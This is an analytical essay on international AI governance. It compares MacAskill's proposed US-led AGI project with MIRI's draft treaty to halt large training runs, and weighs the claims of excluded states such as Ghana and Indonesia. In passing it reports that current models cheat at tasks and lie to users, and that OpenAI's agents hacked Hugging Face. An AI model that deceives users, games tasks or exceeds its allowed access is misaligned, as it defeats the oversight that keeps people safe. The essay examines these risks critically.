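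A national AI program can be worthwhile without reaching the frontier. Nigerian engineers who had trained smaller models could check an American AGI's advice, adapt open-weight models and tell their government whether an offer was any good. This would give Nigeria more independence than remote access alone, but it would not stop a project with AGI from dominating the country.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

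Open-weight models are the best alternative most countries have now, and the strongest are mostly Chinese. Finke, citing 2026 data, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the best open-weight models trail the frontier by months. A model that old may be nearly as good as the newest one for diagnosing patients or drafting budgets.

A seven-month delay could matter far more if AI began to speed up AI research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer seven months behind needs about twice as much computing power to match the leader. In the extreme scenario MacAskill describes, algorithms become 100,000 times as efficient within a year, and the same developer would need about 800 times as much. Open-weight models are therefore a good substitute for today's frontier models but might be a poor one for AGI.

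Chinese developers publish their model weights because it suits them or their government, and either could decide to end the supply. If China joined MacAskill's project, as he hopes, Chinese companies would need the project's permission to train frontier models. That might make the world safer, but it would remove the main competitor that outsiders could turn to.

If Ghana quarreled with Washington or Beijing, it could keep using a model it had already downloaded, provided it had its own chips, electricity and engineers. It would still lose access to anything only AGI could do, but its hospitals could stay open, so a threat to cut it off would be less frightening. Ghana would need to download the models and buy the computers before it signed, since it might not be able to buy frontier chips afterward.

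## Does the danger of misaligned AI override these claims?

The danger of misaligned AI gives other states a strong reason to stop Brazil from building superintelligence, but it gives them the same reason to stop the United States. It also does little to defeat Brazil's claims to a say, a share and security. A more even-handed response would be to stop everyone. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would ban the same training runs for every member, but at first only the United States and China would control how the rules worked.

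### The override argument

At its strongest, the argument goes:

1. Sovereignty lets a state run its own affairs. It doesn't include a right to expose other peoples to a serious risk of extinction.
2. With present methods, anyone who builds superintelligence creates such a risk.
3. Each additional developer adds to the risk, and a halt with gaps lets the least careful developers take the lead.
4. Therefore other states may stop any state from building superintelligence.

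The first premise is hard to deny. A government that kept live smallpox in an unlocked shed could not answer its neighbors' objections by saying the shed was on its own land.

The second is more controversial. MIRI's researchers defend it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by describing how developers make AI. An automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody understands them well enough to predict how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers can't write a goal directly into the model. Current models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to users despite efforts to prevent this, and a superintelligence with the same faults might leave nobody able to correct them.

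On the third premise, MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI thinks that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to halt development. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is more than 800 million expected deaths, so only an extraordinary benefit could justify the risk.

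### What the argument proves

The argument applies to an American-led project as much as to Brazil. The project might promise to stop at AGI, but AGI that could do AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. MIRI therefore wants to halt development before anyone builds AGI.

Defenders of the project need another premise to exempt it. They could argue that the project would be unusually careful, but someone outside it would have to check that claim.

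They could also argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so the most careful developer should do it. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude everyone else, because a project that can reliably stop others isn't in a race and can wait. If it can't stop them, its plan has the gaps described in the third premise. The best reply is that exclusion would work only for a while, so the project would have to finish before it lost the ability to stop others. That might justify building superintelligence eventually, but not sooner than necessary.

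A simple calculation shows when excluding other developers reduces the risk most. Suppose each developer independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Risk from each developer | One developer | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

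If ten developers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, excluding nine of them would prevent most of the danger. But if present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, as some MIRI researchers believe, excluding nine would barely reduce the danger, because the remaining developer would be almost as dangerous as all ten together. A single project therefore makes most sense to people who think the danger is serious but that careful developers can probably avoid it.

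Real developers' risks would not be independent. If they all relied on the same flawed safety method, the tenth developer would add little to the danger from the first, but if competition made each of them more careless, the tenth would add more than the table shows.

The argument is much weaker against the other claims. The danger may limit how excluded states get a say, since a project that needed 190 governments' consent to shut down a dangerous model would be less safe. But those governments could still vote on restarting it, because a refusal would usually just cause a delay. Similarly, safety is a reason to deny Kenya the model's weights but not to deny it money.

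The claim to security doesn't depend on whether the AI is misaligned. Even if the project solved alignment, the people who controlled the AI could still use it against Pakistan.

### The project's risk to outsiders

Excluded states' strongest reply is that the centralized project would endanger them too. Suppose Ghana gives up developing AGI because of the danger, and the project then begins a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Ghanaians would face the same risk as Americans but have no vote on whether to accept it.

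MacAskill's plan offers outsiders a share of the profits, but this would be poor compensation for the risk to their lives. If the project made $1 trillion a year, five years of payments would come to about $65 per person. Accepting $65 for a 1% chance of death means valuing a life at $6,500, whereas US government agencies commonly use figures above $10 million. Access to AGI could be worth far more to Ghanaians than the cash, so they might still favor the deal. But they should take part in deciding whether the benefits justify the risk.

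A defender could reply that people impose risks on each other all the time. Ghanaians accept some danger from other drivers. But they are also allowed to drive, and they can help choose the traffic laws. Under a centralized project, only the members could impose the risk or set the rules.

It is also not obvious that an American project would be especially careful. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The hack was not a catastrophe, and a government project might have better security than OpenAI. But the hack is a reason to ask for evidence of the project's competence.

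The first premise of the override argument therefore also limits what the project may do. The project should not build AGI unless it can show that the risk is acceptably low, and the people at risk should be able to have independent experts test any claim that it is. So the danger supports these people's claim to a say, at least in deciding what counts as safe enough.

### A halt for everyone

MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, submit its code and data for inspection, and get approval. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Both thresholds are provisional.

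Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for one of 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the ban with a small hidden cluster.

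People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe.

Equal restraint could be stricter for excluded states than exclusion. Under MacAskill's plan, Nigeria could train models up to 10²⁷ FLOP and remain in good standing. MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower, so Nigeria would lose some freedom it could use now in exchange for an assurance that nobody else was taking the larger risk.

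The draft also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods and AI chips. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then take only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week, so at that rate limits on computing power alone would gradually stop working.

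But these research limits would be a heavy burden. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, and a Kenyan computer scientist in a related field might have to answer questions from American and Chinese officials. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

### Who would run the halt

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern MIRI's treaty. The Council could admit other members, but any decision to act would have to be unanimous. It would also appoint the head of the technical body and pay the regular costs.

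Other members could propose amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them. Any amendment it adopted would bind all members. An NPT amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so Kenya would have less protection against unwelcome changes under MIRI's treaty than it has under the NPT.

Enforcement would be unequal too. Companies in Nairobi and Texas would both need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run, but one of those inspectors would represent the Texas company's own government. Surprise inspections would require the Council's unanimous agreement, so the United States could block one on its own territory, but Kenya could not. China would presumably treat a blocked inspection as a sign of cheating. Both China and the United States would also run their own intelligence operations, while Kenya would mostly have to trust what they told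 it.

MIRI argues that a halt is impossible without the two leading powers and that a small Council can act quickly. These are good reasons to give each of those powers a veto over raising the limits, but not to deny everyone else one. The head of the technical body could already tighten the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, and requiring India or the African Union to consent to any increase would not affect that authority. It would, however, lead to more deadlock if the limits proved unnecessarily strict.

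### States that refuse to join

If Indonesia refused to join MIRI's treaty, members would generally not sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell it any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in nearly all current phones and laptops. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could ban Indonesian AI services and restrict raw materials for the country's AI industry.

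The draft also includes incentives to join, such as access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, technical assistance and help with costs. Indonesia could apparently still rent monitored chips remotely without joining, although the draft suggests members could end this too.

MacAskill's plan is more lenient than MIRI's treaty toward a state that stays out but trains nothing dangerous, because that state remains in good standing. Under MIRI's treaty, Indonesia would lose access to chips even if it had no wish to train large models, because without inspections other states couldn't be sure what it was doing. But Indonesia could accept inspections without joining. MIRI suggests this for Taiwan, which already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT. Offering all outsiders the same arrangement would preserve most of the safety benefit without making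 them accept the Council's authority over everything else.

Indonesia would face much greater danger if it exceeded the limit. The draft treats any unauthorized training run above the threshold as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under that rule, a translation model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation could expose Indonesia to sabotage or, as a last resort, a military attack that would probably be illegal.

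An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, could not aim at regime change or annexation, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. But one member could decide to attack, and the Council would review its decision. If that member were the United States, the Council apparently could not rule against it without U.S. agreement. A fairer procedure would let Indonesia rebut the assumption by showing inspectors the model, unless there was no time.

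If a credible danger of extinction could justify disabling a data center in Jakarta, it could also justify disabling one in Texas. MIRI's draft allows this in principle, since any member may act against any violator, but Indonesia could not attack the United States without risking ruin. Anyone who would approve of the attack in Jakarta but condemn the one in Texas needs a reason other than the danger, which could be the same in both cases.

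Leaving the treaty would not restore Indonesia's freedom. Under the treaty's terms, a departing member would spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters, and other states could still act against it if it later raced for superintelligence. This makes sense for a country with thousands of advanced chips, but it makes joining close to irreversible.

### Comparing the two designs

| | MacAskill's project | MIRI's draft |
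|---|---|---|
| Who may train the largest models | The project, or others with its permission | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions |
| Limit for an Indonesian developer | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² |
| Who controls changes to the limit | The project's members, led by the United States | The United States and China, at first |
| Main trade penalty | Loss of AI-related trade for training above the limit | Loss of chip imports for refusing to join |
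| Planned end | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | When the danger is no longer catastrophic |

Any restriction should be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would reduce the danger as much. MacAskill's exclusion of outsiders meets this test only if someone must build AGI soon. MIRI's proposed halt doesn't depend on that assumption, and it would also prevent accidents by the project itself. But either design could give outsiders more authority and still be safe.

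The burden should also be proportionate to the danger. MIRI's halt might last decades and would postpone medical advances that could save many lives, perhaps especially in countries with few doctors. Such a halt is reasonable if it avoids a 10% chance of extinction, but much harder to defend if the chance is one in a million. MacAskill's higher limit burdens ordinary developers less, but his project leaves outsiders exposed to more of the danger.

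MIRI's draft is more even-handed than MacAskill's plan because the United States would give up its technological lead, whereas MacAskill's plan would give it most of the votes and profits. A government that says a danger justifies sacrifices is more believable if it makes some itself. Even so, both designs would require states such as Indonesia to live under rules that a few other states could change.

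### The disputed facts

Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most gave a lower chance. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. These are personal judgments, but it would be reckless to ignore a danger that so many people in the field take seriously, especially since the head of a leading AI company has little reason to exaggerate the case for stopping AI development.

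It is also unclear whether a monopoly would make catastrophe less likely. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A monopoly mainly helps with the last. It may make risks harder to evaluate if nobody outside the monopoly can examine the models.

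Centralization might also lead rivals to rush. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19%. A centralized American project then cuts the American risk to 5%, but China rushes to catch up and its risk rises to 15%. The combined risk is still about 19%. Centralizing would help if China joined or kept to its earlier pace, so the case for it depends heavily on China's response.

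If training a dangerous AGI took 10²⁷ FLOP, MIRI's figures imply that an excluded state could do it in about two years with 16,000 H100s. The chips would cost around $500 million at 2025 prices. Brazil could afford that, although it would also need engineers, electricity and the right methods. AGI might also take far more computing power, as MacAskill's trillion-dollar estimate for the largest training runs implies.

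Refusing to sell chips could therefore keep Brazil out for some time, but probably not permanently. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after a little over six years, training the same system would take a thousandth of the computation. Sixteen H100s could then train it in two years. This is a reason to control chips before outsiders have large stocks of them, but not a reason to treat Brazil as an urgent threat today, because the leading American and Chinese developers are much closer to building something dangerous.

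### Official positions in late 2026

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle its growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). This makes it difficult for his government to argue that the danger of misaligned AI overrides other states' claims, because if the danger is too small to justify international limits on American companies, it is also too small to justify them on Brazilian ones.

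Some of the people who would probably build AGI take a different view. Amodei has called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis support the idea but have not helped work out the details.

The United States and China agreed later in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding during an accident, but the agreement is far from a joint halt. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. India could make the same argument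 about a project that asked it to stop.

The Finnish and Norwegian call of 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closer to what excluded states could accept. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of ability. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed it, as did the leaders of four of MacAskill's nine proposed founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands). Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The call would give outsiders a place in the discussion, but it doesn't ask for a power to stop anyone.

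On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing risks such as loss of control. Their *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also commits them to publish non-sensitive test results. These results would help Ghana judge a project's safety claims if the project took part.

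France signed the Paris declaration but also wants to build frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop open frontier models, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. This would reduce dependence on the United States and China. But if the models became dangerous, nobody could recall the published weights, so the override argument would count against Macron's plan as well as an American monopoly.

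States can also act without a treaty. Aguirre, who leads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, urges every country to license AI developers, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut unsafe companies out of its market. An excluded state could do this under its existing sovereignty. Kenya's market is probably too small to change an American company's plans, but India's or the European Union's might be large enough.
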